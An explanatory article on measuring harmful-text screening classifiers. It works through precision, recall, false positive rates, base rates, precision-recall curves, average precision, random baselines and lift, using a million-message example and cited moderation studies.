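# Precision, recall and the base rate when a classifier screens text for harm

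## How a text screen works and how its errors are counted

A text screen is software that searches a large stream of messages, posts or chatbot conversations for the few that may involve harm, such as a plan for suicide or a threat against a named person. Social networks and the makers of AI chatbots run such screens because no staff could read everything that users write. Most screens are built around a classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples to tell one kind of text from another. Usually the classifier selects a small enough set of texts for people to read, and they decide what to do about each case.

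Every screen lets some harmful messages through and flags some harmless ones. To flag a message is to mark it as suspected harm and send it on, usually to a human reviewer. Engineers describe these errors with a few percentages, chiefly recall, precision and the false positive rate. These are simple to define but easy to mix up, because harmful messages are rare. If a million messages include a thousand harmful ones, 1% of the harmful messages is ten, while 1% of the harmless messages is close to ten thousand.

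### From message to action

A free tool that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, offers to software developers illustrates the first step. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide explains that the tool takes a text or an image and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories of harm. Higher scores mean greater confidence that the category applies. In the guide's example, a single frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, 0.38 for graphic violence, and close to zero in the other categories. The tool also returns a yes or no for each category, which in this case is yes for violence and no for graphic violence.

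The screen flags an item when its score is at or above a cut-off called the threshold. In the war film example, the threshold for violence must be at or below 0.86, and the one for graphic violence must be above 0.38. Developers can also ignore the tool's flags and apply their own thresholds to the raw scores, though OpenAI warns that these may need adjusting whenever it upgrades the underlying model. Moving a threshold changes which items the screen flags but doesn't change the classifier. A score of 0.86 doesn't guarantee that 86 out of 100 such images are violent. How often a given score is right depends partly on how common violent images are in the stream, which the tool does not measure.

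Anthropic builds its classifiers from its own chatbot, Claude. Its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several of them running at once during a conversation, each checking for one kind of violation. These classifiers also produce scores, which Anthropic keeps for seven years, according to an older support note. Both companies also use cruder detectors, such as hash-matching, which compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known illegal images. Such a detector may not give a graded score, but it still either flags an item or doesn't, which is all the counting below requires.

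A person then reads the flagged item. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a procedure in which trained staff review the flagged conversation or account in context, because an automated system can detect a worrying signal but miss the intent. The reviewer may dismiss the case, escalate it for closer investigation, or find that the user broke the rules, in which case the company aims to cut off access immediately. The company notifies the police only when it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people. It did so more than 200 times between July and September 2026, according to Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026).

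Suspected self-harm can follow a different route. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adult users name a friend or relative for the company to alert. The automated system raises the concern, and a small trained team reviews it before any notification goes out. The target for the review is under an hour, which is demanding given how much there is to read. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* portrays a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages.

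Some flags trigger a response without human review. When Anthropic's suicide and self-harm classifier fires, a banner with helplines appears in the chat. Other classifiers at the company can add instructions that steer Claude's next reply. *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older Anthropic account, describes human reviewers who decide edge cases and audit the automated systems. The harm from a wrong flag depends on the response it leads to. An unneeded banner is a small nuisance, a wrongly closed account is a real loss to its owner, and a needless police visit can be much worse.

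A screen may count a message, a conversation, a post or a user as one item. This choice has to be made before any errors are counted, but figures are often published without stating it. OpenAI notes that a message can look harmless by itself but alarming as part of a long pattern, which is a reason to judge whole conversations or accounts. In the worked example below, the item is a single message.

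### What "harmful" means

To tell whether a flag is right or wrong, someone must know whether the item was harmful. No instrument can measure this, so people judge items against a written policy. An item that is harmful under the policy is a *positive*, and an item that is not is a *negative*.

Whether a flag is an error depends on the wording of the policy. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) defines the categories behind the thirteen scores. The violence category covers any content that depicts death, violence or physical injury, so the flag on the war film is correct even though nobody is in danger. Flagging a short story in which a character takes her own life is correct under "self-harm", which includes depictions, but an error under "self-harm/intent", which requires that the speaker express an intention of their own. Hateful remarks about chess players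 count as harassment, not hate, because chess players are not a protected group. Anthropic's self-harm classifier flags fiction about suicide on purpose, so a novelist who sees the helpline banner is not seeing a malfunction.

Other errors are unambiguous. In April 2026, OpenAI's developer forum listed a complaint that the word "elimination" in a maths query had triggered flags for self-harm and violence.

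Many cases fall between those two sorts. Careful people disagree about what the policy requires in them, and only the user may know what they intended. Companies sometimes reverse their decisions. From January to June 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, the company banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 of the bans, a little over a tenth of those appealed. These numbers don't give an error rate for the classifiers, because Anthropic also bans accounts for reasons unrelated to harmful text, such as use from an unsupported region, and the great majority of banned users never appealed.

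### Counting a million messages

Suppose that a service receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 are harmful under its policy. At a particular threshold, the screen flags 800 of the harmful messages and 1% of the 999,000 harmless ones, which is 9,990 messages. These numbers are invented, but the error rates would be respectable for a real screen. Each message falls into one of four groups.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
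|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 800 (true positives) | 9,990 (false positives) | 10,790 |
| **Not flagged** | 200 (false negatives) | 989,010 (true negatives) | 989,210 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The second word of each label gives the screen's result, and the first word tells whether that result was correct. A false negative, or miss, is a harmful message that the screen classified as harmless.

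All the usual measures come from dividing one number in this table by another.

The **base rate** is the share of all messages that are harmful, here 1,000 out of 1,000,000, or 0.1%. Epidemiologists call it prevalence, and it is often written as π in formulas. It is a property of the traffic and doesn't depend on the screen.

**Recall** is the share of harmful messages that the screen flags. Here it flags 800 out of 1,000, so recall is 80%. Recall is also called the true positive rate or, in medicine, sensitivity. The other 200 harmful messages are misses. Reviewers don't see them because they are mixed in with 989,010 harmless messages that also went unflagged, which makes recall hard to measure in practice.

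The **false positive rate** is the share of the harmless messages that the screen flags: 9,990 out of 999,000, or 1%.

**Precision** is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, here 800 out of 10,790, or 7.4%. In medicine it is called positive predictive value. A reviewer who works through the flagged messages will find one harmful message in every thirteen or fourteen.

### A 1% false positive rate does not mean that 1% of flags are wrong

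Most people who hear that a screen has a false positive rate of 1% take it to mean that one flag in a hundred is a mistake. In the example, 9,990 flags out of 10,790 are mistakes, which is 92.6%. Both percentages are correct, and both have the same 9,990 messages on top. They differ in what lies underneath:

- false positive rate = 9,990 / 999,000 = 1% (out of all *harmless* messages)
- share of flags that are wrong = 9,990 / 10,790 = 92.6% (out of all *flagged* messages)

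Statisticians call the second quantity the false discovery rate, and it is always 100% minus the precision. The similar names do not help.

Probability notation shows the difference between the false positive rate and the share of flags that are wrong. The false positive rate is P(flagged | harmless), the probability that a harmless message is flagged. The share of wrong flags is P(harmless | flagged), the probability that a flagged message is harmless. A user who has sent one harmless message cares about the first probability, which is only one in a hundred. A reviewer who opens a flagged message needs the second, and should expect to find nothing wrong. Recall can be misread in the same way. A recall of 80% means that the screen finds 80% of the harmful messages, not that 80% of its flags are correct.

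For only 1% of its flags to be wrong, a screen with 800 true positives could have only about eight false ones. Eight out of 999,000 harmless messages is a false positive rate of roughly 0.0008%, more than a thousand times lower than the screen's 1% rate. The rate has to be this low because there are 999 harmless messages for every harmful one, so even a small error rate on harmless messages can produce far more false flags than true ones.

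A false positive rate is hard to interpret without its unit, because 1% per message is not the same as 1% per user. If errors fell at random, someone who sent 100 harmless messages would have about a 63% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). In practice they will not fall at random. A crime writer will probably collect many flags, and a person asking for recipes almost none.

### Why accuracy misleads

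Most people would first measure accuracy, the share of all messages that the screen classifies correctly. In the example, that is 800 true positives plus 989,010 true negatives out of a million messages, or just under 99.0%.

A tool that never flags anything is wrong about the 1,000 harmful messages and right about the 999,000 others, so its accuracy is 99.9%. That is almost a full percentage point higher than the real screen's accuracy, even though the tool finds none of the harmful messages.

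A screen is more accurate than a tool that flags nothing only if more than half of its flags are right, that is, only if its precision is above 50%. Compared with flagging nothing, each flag on a harmful message turns a wrong answer into a right one, and each flag on a harmless message turns a right answer into a wrong one. The screen therefore gains 800 correct answers and loses 9,990, a net loss of 9,190 in a million, which is the gap between 99.9% and 98.981%. Where harm is as rare as one message in a thousand, a useful screen may have precision far below 50%. Comparing tools by accuracy also assumes that missing a suicidal message is no worse than wasting a reviewer's minute on a harmless one, which few people would accept if it were put to them plainly.

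Recall and precision avoid this problem because neither formula includes the 989,010 true negatives. The empty tool has a recall of zero, and its precision is undefined because there are no flags to divide by.

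## Reading a precision-recall curve

The example screen has 80% recall and 7.4% precision at one threshold, and both values can change with the threshold. A precision-recall curve plots the pair of values for every threshold, with recall on the horizontal axis and precision on the vertical axis. The strictest thresholds are at the left end and the loosest at the right. Each point is an operating point, which is a threshold the company could use, together with its error rates.

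### A curve from ten messages

Drawing a curve takes a set of messages that people have already labelled, and the classifier's score for each. Suppose there are ten. Sorted from the highest score to the lowest, their labels run

H H N H N N N H N N

where H stands for harmful and N for harmless. A threshold just under the top score flags only the first message. A threshold just under the second score flags two, and so on, so going down the list one message at a time covers every threshold that matters. Four of the messages are harmful, which means that each H adds 25 percentage points of recall.

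| Messages flagged | Latest label | Harmful among them | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H | 1 | 25% | 100% |
| 2 | H | 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | N | 2 | 50% | 66.7% |
| 4 | H | 3 | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | N | 3 | 75% | 60% |
| 6 | N | 3 | 75% | 50% |
| 7 | N | 3 | 75% | 42.9% |
| 8 | H | 4 | 100% | 50% |
| 9 | N | 4 | 100% | 44.4% |
| 10 | N | 4 | 100% | 40% |

The line through these points zigzags. Each N moves it straight down, because one more wrong flag lowers precision and leaves recall unchanged. Each H moves it right, because recall rises, and also up unless precision is already 100%. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results*, part of a textbook on search engines, describes this shape as a saw-tooth. AudioLabs, a research institute in Erlangen, teaches it with an example that also has relevant items at ranks 1, 2, 4 and 8.

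Precision doesn't always fall as recall rises. Going from seven flags to eight improves both. Stopping after the seventh message is a bad choice because it finds the same three harmful messages as stopping after the fourth, with three more false flags. In this list, the only stopping points worth considering are those right after a harmful message. Charts often remove the sawtooth shape by plotting, at each level of recall, the highest precision found at that level or any higher one. The result is a staircase that only goes down, and it makes the classifier look slightly better than it is.

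A precision-recall curve depends only on the order of the scores, so any change that preserves their order leaves the curve the same, as the textbook chapter *Precision-Recall Curves and Average Precision* notes. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested six general-purpose language models as moderators and found all six overconfident. Rescaling each model's confidence with a single number cut the gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing the order of the items. Such rescaling makes scores easier to interpret but doesn't change the curve.

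### Average precision

Average precision summarises the curve in one number. It is the mean of the precision values at each point where a harmful message turns up. In the list of ten, those values are 100%, 100%, 75% and 50%, so average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.81. A harmful message that the method never retrieves counts as zero.

scikit-learn's *Precision-Recall*, the documentation of a widely used software library, gives the same quantity as a sum over thresholds:

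AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ

Here Rₙ and Pₙ are the recall and precision at the nth threshold. Each precision is weighted by the recall gained since the previous threshold, so a step that adds only harmless messages contributes nothing. On the plot, the sum is the area under a staircase, which makes average precision roughly the area under the curve. A perfect ranking scores 1. The worst possible ranking scores above 0, because if the four harmful messages came last in the list, the precisions on reaching them would still average 0.28.

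### Five thresholds on a million messages

Ten messages are enough to show the mechanics, but four of them are harmful, a much higher share than in real traffic. In the running example, 1,000 messages in a million are harmful. Here is the same classifier at five thresholds, from strict to loose.

| Recall | False positive rate | Precision | Harmful messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
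| 40% | 0.02% | 66.7% | 400 | 200 |
| 60% | 0.1% | 37.5% | 600 | 999 |
| 80% | 1% | 7.4% | 800 | 9,990 |
| 95% | 10% | 0.9% | 950 | 99,900 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 999,000 |

At the left end of the curve, reviewers receive 600 messages, and two out of three are harmful. A small team could handle that volume, but 600 other harmful messages never reach the team.

Then the curve falls steeply. Lowering the threshold to raise recall from 60% to 80% catches another 200 harmful messages, but it increases the number of flagged messages from about 1,600 to 10,790, so precision falls to about a fifth of its previous value. The remaining harmful messages have scores much like those of ordinary ones, so lowering the threshold further adds mostly harmless text. At 95% recall, reviewers read about 106 messages for every harmful one.

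At the right end of the curve, the classifier flags everything. Recall is 100%, and precision is 0.1%, the base rate, because the flagged texts include all of the traffic. Every classifier's curve on this traffic ends at that point.

A steep fall in the curve is useful because it means that a stricter threshold can raise precision substantially. Some curves are low even at the left end, where thresholds are strictest. *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (2026) tested small classifiers that predict when a human facilitator should step into an online discussion. Precision was low at every threshold and barely changed as the threshold rose, while recall fell quickly. With a curve like that, a stricter threshold gives reviewers fewer items to check but hardly raises the share that are correctly flagged, so the study leans towards a looser threshold.

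The five thresholds in the table give an average precision of about 0.36:

0.40 × 66.7% + 0.20 × 37.5% + 0.20 × 7.4% + 0.15 × 0.9% + 0.05 × 0.1% ≈ 0.36

About three quarters of that total comes from the strictest threshold. The two loosest thresholds together catch the last 200 harmful messages but add less than 0.002. A company that cares mostly about those 200 messages will therefore learn little from the total. Researchers also disagree about whether it is a good way to compare classifiers.

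### Why a ruler gives the wrong precision

At 70% recall, which falls between two rows of the table, precision is 11.3%. Drawing a straight line between the points at 60% and 80% recall gives 22.5%, which is too high.

If the company has only those two thresholds and wants 70% recall, it can pick one of them at random for each message, with equal probability. On average it will flag 700 harmful messages, halfway between 600 and 800, and about 5,495 harmless ones, halfway between 999 and 9,990. Precision is therefore 700 / 6,195, or 11.3%. This is well below the midpoint of the two precisions, about 22%, because the looser threshold produces almost seven times as many flags as the stricter one. A company that read precision off a straight line between the two points would hire enough reviewers for about 3,100 flags and receive almost 6,200.

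Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, set out the general method. Between two points A and B, work out how many extra false positives come with each extra true positive:

s = (FP_B − FP_A) / (TP_B − TP_A)

For x extra true positives beyond A, precision is then

(TP_A + x) / (TP_A + x + FP_A + s·x)

In the running example, s is about 45, and x = 100 gives the 11.3%. Their illustration has 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, and precision falls from 50% at point A to 25% at point B, which has five more true positives. The correct precision values between the points are 37.5%, 31.8%, 28.6% and 26.5%. Half of the drop comes with the first additional true positive, so the true curve lies below a straight line from A to B.

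Straight-line interpolation between two points works on the ROC curve, an older plot of recall against the false positive rate, but not on the precision-recall curve. Recall and the false positive rate each divide by a fixed total, while precision divides by the number of flags, which changes with the threshold.

A real threshold somewhere between the two might do better or worse than the coin, and the only way to find out is to count its flags. If it does worse, the company can toss the coin instead. Davis and Goadrich use this idea to build an "achievable" curve, dropping every threshold that a mixture of two others would beat. They say developers should pick the surviving thresholds on separate tuning data, since picking them on the test set makes the result look better than it is. *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (2026) recommends the achievable curve for judging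 how well a set of forecasts separates one outcome from the other.

The error from joining points with straight lines depends on how far apart the points are. In an extreme case from Davis and Goadrich, the only known point has 2% recall at 100% precision, in data with 433 positives and 56,164 negatives. Straight lines from there to the right end give an area under the curve of 0.50, while correct interpolation gives 0.031. The staircase of average precision avoids the problem because it uses the precision of the right-hand point for the whole step, as *Inherent Limits on Topology-Based Link Prediction* (2023) explains. In the running example, the staircase gives 0.36, Davis and Goadrich's method 0.39, and straight lines 0.42. An older scikit-learn reference page, *sklearn.metrics.average_precision_score*, warns that the straight-line area "can be too optimistic".

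### The left end rests on very few messages

The part of the curve that looks best is also the least reliable, because precision at the very top of any list is either 100% or 0%, depending on a single message. If the first and third messages in the list of ten swapped places, putting a harmless message at the top, average precision would fall from 0.81 to 0.60. Swapping the eighth and tenth messages would lower it only to 0.79.

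Large data sets reduce this problem but don't remove it. In a test set with 10,000 harmless messages, precision at a false positive rate of 0.02%, the strictest row of the table, depends on just two false positives. Two more by chance would double the false positive rate. *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation* (2012) notes that researchers often leave out the low-recall part when they calculate the area under the curve, partly because precision varies so much there. Stanford NLP likewise ranks precision over the first few results as the least stable of the common measures.

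Plotting software can hide the instability. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, examined ten tools that calculate the area under the curve. They found that some always start the curve in the top left corner, at zero recall and 100% precision, whatever the data. If the running example's curve started there and straight lines joined the points, its area would be 0.49 instead of 0.36.

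### Curves that cross

One classifier is clearly better than another when its curve is higher at every level of recall, but the curves often cross. Suppose a second classifier ranks the same ten messages as N H H H H N N N N N. It ranks a harmless message first, and its average precision is 0.68, well below the first classifier's 0.81. But a team that must find all four harmful messages would read five messages with the second classifier and eight with the first. The first classifier has higher precision below 75% recall, the two are equal at 75%, and the second has higher precision above that.

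Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, measured a crossing of this kind in real systems. They had language models classify text as safe or unsafe, either directly or after writing a chain of reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy, but with the threshold set to allow at most a 1% false positive rate, a model they had trained for the task caught 40.0% of the unsafe text without reasoning and 13.8% with it. The gap narrowed at 3% and 5%, and reasoning did better only at looser thresholds. Davis and Goadrich proved that, on a given data set, one curve is higher throughout on the precision-recall plot exactly when it is higher throughout on the ROC plot, so curves that cross on one plot also cross on the other.

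If those rates held for the million messages, either version would send reviewers 9,990 harmless messages. The direct version would also send them 400 harmful ones, and the reasoning version 138. At its default setting, the reasoning version has a high average recall of 76.9%, but its false positive rate is 15.3%, which would mean roughly 153,000 false flags in the example.

### Yes or no gives one point and no curve

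Many companies now screen text by giving a general language model the policy and the message and asking whether the message breaks the rules. If the model answers only yes or no, there is no score to set a threshold on, so the result is one operating point instead of a curve.

*"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) reports that Anthropic's small model Haiku judged 1,251,487 comments from news sites and labeled 22.3% of them toxic. Measured against human labels, its recall was 65.1% and its false positive rate was 18.8%. These three percentages imply that between 7% and 8% of the comments were toxic and that about 22% of the flags were right. Because Haiku gave only a yes-or-no answer for each comment, the results don't show what its precision would have been at 40% or 90% recall.

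The single points also vary widely between models. Hu found one model that flagged 85% of harmless items and another that missed 54% of harmful ones. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), one model's decisions on a hate speech data set had a precision of 72.3% and a recall of 6.1%. The model could be a weak classifier or a good one with a very strict cut-off, and these two percentages aren't enough to tell which. The company also can't adjust a tool with only one point when its policy changes. *FlexGuard* (2026) makes this its main objection to moderators that choose between "safe" and "unsafe", and proposes continuous risk scores instead.

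Software will report an area under the curve even when a classifier produces only a single point. Chen and colleagues tested ten tools on a classifier that labeled each blood cell as one type or not, without giving a score. The tools reported six different areas, from 0.416 to 0.684, only because they drew the line to and from that point differently.

One easy way to get more points on a precision-recall curve from a language model is to add a grade to its output. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a moderation model, Qwen3Guard, that sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe. Counting "controversial" as a flag gives one operating point, and not counting it gives another.

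Asking the model to state its confidence from 0 to 100 works badly at strict thresholds. When Chegini and colleagues tried this with the model QwQ-32B, answering without reasoning, recall at a 1% false positive rate averaged 10.0%, and it was zero on several data sets. They attribute this to the model stating its confidence in coarse steps, so that many messages share a score and no threshold can separate them.

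Just before it writes its verdict, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the probability of "unsafe" can serve as the score. Using this score raised the same model's recall to 30.6%. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) also uses such probabilities, and sets the threshold on separate validation data to meet a target for precision or recall.

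A classifier's probabilities help only if they vary. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) tested a moderation model that reasons before its verdict and found 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. Reasoning seems to push models towards certainty even when they are wrong. In one case from Chegini and colleagues, the probability that a harmless message was unsafe climbed from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned. When nearly all the harmful messages and many harmless ones share the top score, no threshold can separate them. The model Na tested kept only about a tenth of its recall at a 1% false positive rate.

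## Why flagging at random gives a precision equal to the base rate

The screen in the running example has a precision of 7.4%. Whether that is poor depends on the precision a company would get without a classifier. The simplest comparison is a screen that flags messages at random. Its precision is the base rate, here 0.1%, which a few lines of counting can prove.

### Counting the random flags

Suppose the random screen flags each message with 1% probability. It will flag about 10 of the 1,000 harmful messages and about 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Its precision is therefore 10 / 10,000, or 0.1%. The real screen produces the same 9,990 false flags at its 1% false positive rate, but it catches 800 harmful messages instead of 10.

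The result doesn't depend on the 1%. Let the probability be q, the number of messages N and the base rate π. Then, on average:

- true flags = q × πN
- false flags = q × (1 − π)N
- precision = qπN / (qπN + q(1 − π)N) = π
- recall = qπN / πN = q

Every term in the precision formula contains q, so q cancels. A higher q raises recall and the number of messages to read in the same proportion but does not change precision. On the precision-recall plot, random flagging is a horizontal line at height π, the baseline precision. To reach 80% recall by random flagging, reviewers would have to read 800,000 messages, compared with 10,790 with the classifier.

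Here, dividing one average count by another gives the average of the ratio, which isn't always the case. Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk (2025) prove this for a list in random order in *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings*. Each place in the list has the same chance, π, of holding a positive, so the expected precision of the first k items is π for any k.

*MoVa* (2025), a paper on detecting moral values in text, describes a random classifier that flags items exactly as often as positives occur, 19.23% of the time. Its precision and recall are both 19.23%. Recall matches the base rate only because the flagging rate, q, equals it here, whereas precision would match it at any nonzero q.

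A classifier can have a precision equal to the base rate without flagging at random. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) notes that if a classifier's scores have the same distribution for positives and negatives, its recall equals its false positive rate at every threshold. A rule that flags every message with an even number of characters would probably do no better than random flagging, and neither would a classifier that has learned nothing relevant to the policy.

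### A diagonal on one plot, a moving line on the other

On the ROC plot, random flagging gives points on the diagonal from the bottom left to the top right, whatever the base rate, because recall and the false positive rate both equal q. The area under that diagonal is always 0.5. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, contrast this with the precision-recall baseline, which changes with the base rate. That baseline is 0.5 when positives and negatives are equally common, 0.09 when there are ten negatives for each positive, and 0.001 in the running example, where it would be hard to distinguish from the horizontal axis.

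The area under the random line is also π, so the example classifier's average precision of 0.36 should be compared with 0.001. A reader used to ROC plots, where random guessing gives an area of 0.5, could mistake 0.36 for worse than chance.

In short lists, average precision has a higher chance level than π, because each positive counts towards the precision at its own place in the list. For a list of N items with m positives, the formula from Manzhos and colleagues reduces to

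expected average precision = (1/N) × [N(m − 1)/(N − 1) + H × (N − m)/(N − 1)]

where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N. For the list of ten messages in the previous section, four of them harmful, this gives 0.53 instead of 0.40. The first classifier's 0.81 is still above chance, but not by as much as it seemed. Of the 210 ways to arrange four harmful messages among ten, 12 score at least as high, so a random order would match or beat that classifier about 6% of the time. With a million messages the correction vanishes: chance level is 0.00101 instead of 0.001.

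### One random batch can contain nothing

Flagging at random gives a precision equal to the base rate when averaged over many draws. If reviewers pull 1,000 messages at random from traffic with a 0.1% base rate, they will find one harmful message on average, but any single batch may contain none or several.

| Harmful messages in the batch | Probability | Precision the reviewers observe |
|---|---|---|
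| 0 | 37% | 0% |
| 1 | 37% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 18% | 0.2% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 0.3% or higher |

If 1 in 1,000 messages is harmful, a random batch of 1,000 has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing none. A company that checked one such batch could conclude that its service had no harmful messages, or three times as many as it really had. Reviewers would need to read about 3,000 messages to have a 95% chance of seeing a harmful one.

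The number of harmful messages among the classifier's flags varies much less in relative terms. A batch of 1,000 flags contains 74 harmful messages on average, and usually between 58 and 91.

Real samples have the same problem with the rarest kinds of harm. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), an audit of Twitter, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues had annotators label 30,000 random tweets in each of eight languages. The English sample contained 58 hateful tweets, enough for a rough base rate of 0.19%. Only one of the 58 was violent, so the true rate of violent hateful tweets could be several times higher than one in 30,000, or far lower.

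### Lift

Lift is precision divided by the base rate. For the example screen it is 7.4% / 0.1%, or 74, so a reviewer who reads flagged messages finds 74 times as many harmful messages per thousand read as one who reads messages at random. Dividing recall by the share of all messages flagged, 80% / 1.079%, also gives 74.

Here are the five thresholds from the previous section, compared with reading the same number of messages at random.

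| Recall | Messages read | Harmful found with the classifier | Harmful found at random, on average | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 600 | 400 | 0.6 | 667 |
| 60% | 1,599 | 600 | 1.6 | 375 |
| 80% | 10,790 | 800 | 10.8 | 74 |
| 95% | 100,850 | 950 | 101 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

At the threshold that gives 95% recall, precision is only 0.9%, but reviewers still find harm more than nine times as fast as they would by reviewing texts at random. A large lift doesn't make individual flags trustworthy, since even at 74 times the baseline precision, more than nine flags in ten are wrong.

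Drug researchers call the same ratio the enrichment factor. They rank a library of molecules by predicted activity against a disease target, then divide the share of active molecules near the top by the share in the whole library. *TopU-LBVS* (2026) reports it for the top 1% and the top 10%, and describes the 10% figure as preferable because it is more stable in a small library, where the top 1% holds few molecules. Random ranking gives an enrichment factor of 1.

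Precision can't exceed 100%, so lift can't exceed 1/π, which is 1,000 in the running example. In a balanced test set, where half the items are harmful, the maximum is 2, because a perfect classifier has a precision of 100% and flagging at random already has a precision of 50%. A lift of 74 is impossible there, so a lift measured on a balanced set can't be compared with one measured on real traffic.

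*An Improved Metric and Benchmark for Assessing the Performance of Virtual Screening* (2024) addresses this ceiling in drug research by estimating lift as the share of known active molecules that score above a cut-off, divided by the share of randomly chosen molecules that do. The same method works for text. If 80% of a collection of known harmful messages score above the cut-off, and 1.079% of a random sample of traffic does, lift is 74, and nobody has to label the random sample. But if the known cases are the blatant ones that somebody noticed, they will score higher than typical harmful messages and the estimate will be too high.

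Gain curves take the idea further by rescaling precision so that the baseline is zero on every data set.

### The worst possible curve

"Baseline" suggests a floor, but a screen can do worse than chance. To find the true floor at a given recall, suppose the screen has flagged a share r of the positives, which is rπN items. The worst it can do is to flag every negative as well, all (1 − π)N of them. Its precision is then

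rπN / (rπN + (1 − π)N) = πr / (πr + 1 − π)

*Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation* proves that no screen can go below this curve, and that a ranking which puts every negative ahead of every positive lies on it. In the running example, this minimum precision is 0.04% at 40% recall and 0.08% at 80% recall, and it reaches the baseline of 0.1% at full recall. A precision-recall curve ordinarily falls as recall increases. *Predicting and Validating Protein Interactions Using Network Structure*, a study of protein networks, treats a rising curve as a sign of "perverse retrieval", in which the negatives tend to come out first.

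At a given recall, precision has a floor, because the number of false flags can't exceed the number of negatives. With 100 positives and 200 negatives, for example, a precision of 20% at 60% recall is impossible because it would require 60 true flags and 240 false ones.

When harm is rare, the floor hardly matters, because the area beneath it is about half the base rate, or 0.0005 in the running example. In balanced data it matters a good deal. The area is

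1 + (1 − π) × ln(1 − π) / π

which is 0.31 at a base rate of 50%, so even the worst classifier gets 0.31 there for nothing. The same paper illustrates the consequence with two prediction tasks on a film database. One, predicting gender, has a base rate near 50%, and the other, predicting genre, has one near 5%. An area of 0.4 is worse than guessing on the first task and fairly good on the second.

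A screen's precision falls below the baseline when it flags a larger share of the harmless messages than of the harmful ones. For example, a suicide screen that looks for dramatic language might flag song lyrics and jokes but miss people who write calmly about a plan. Such a screen is still useful, because the harmful share of all messages is π. If the share among flagged messages is below π, the share among unflagged messages must be above it, and reviewers would do better to read those.

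### A keyword list as the rival

No company seriously considers random review as its main way of finding harm. A more realistic alternative to a classifier is a list of words and phrases, which costs almost nothing to run. X's *DSA Transparency Report* describes using patterns of behaviour, text or keywords to flag content for human review, mostly so the company can react quickly to new kinds of violation.

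Tonneau and colleagues searched all 375 million tweets posted on one day in September 2022 for nine phrases in English, French, German and Spanish, all open calls to kill members of a religious or racial group. This is about the most favourable list one could choose for a phrase search. It returned 90 matches. They read each one and judged that five were real calls for violence, a precision of 5.6%. Phrases like these also appear in history lessons, news reports and posts that condemn them.

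The list's precision of 5.6% is about 220 times that of random flagging, since the researchers estimate that 0.025% of tweets are violent hate speech. But its recall is very low, because the nine phrases found only about one in 2,200 of the estimated 11,000 violent hateful tweets that users posted that day in the study's eight languages. The researchers designed the list to test whether Twitter removed blatant hate within ten minutes of posting, and a list built for screening would be far longer. Still, the list's precision is close to the 7.4% of the example classifier, which has 80% recall, so the two would look nearly equal on precision alone.

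A longer keyword list catches more but also matches more innocent text. *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026) describes a collection of posts about social groups that began with keyword lists designed to miss as little as possible. The lists matched many irrelevant posts, such as ones that used "black" only as a colour, and the researchers had to train a separate classifier for each kind of social group to remove them.

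*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of hostility towards AI on Reddit, tested a keyword rule on 382 posts sampled by hand from polarised communities. The strict version kept 113 posts and a looser one kept 156. The paper attributes the missed posts to conflict expressed through images, memes, titles or the setting of a particular forum. The study dropped the keyword rule and kept every post from its chosen forums. The strict rule kept 30% of the sample, but this is only a rough guide to its recall because some of the sampled posts may not have been hostile.

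A fair comparison between a list and a classifier requires reading the same number of messages from each. If the list matches 5,000 messages, the company can take the classifier's 5,000 highest-scoring messages and count the harmful messages in each set. The classifier is worth its cost only if its set contains enough additional harmful messages, or if it finds cases that the list misses.

### User reports as the rival

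Users also flag content, and the precision of their reports varies widely with what counts as a correct report. The *Transparency Report Update* (2025) from Automattic, which runs WordPress.com and Tumblr, covers 16 reports of terrorist content in the first half of 2025. Few of them involved genuine terrorist content, but the company suspended 75% of the reported cases for breaking other rules, usually the one on violent content. The reports therefore had a precision near zero as flags for terrorism and 75% as flags for any violation.

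A ratio of published totals can look like a precision without being one. The social app Jodel (2026) received 675,077 reports of discrimination and violence in its Saudi Arabian data for the second half of 2025, and took 475,876 enforcement actions in that category, excluding those by its automated models. Dividing actions by reports gives 70%. That would be the precision only if each action answered exactly one report, but several people may report the same post, and one bad post may lead to the removal of both the post and its author's account.

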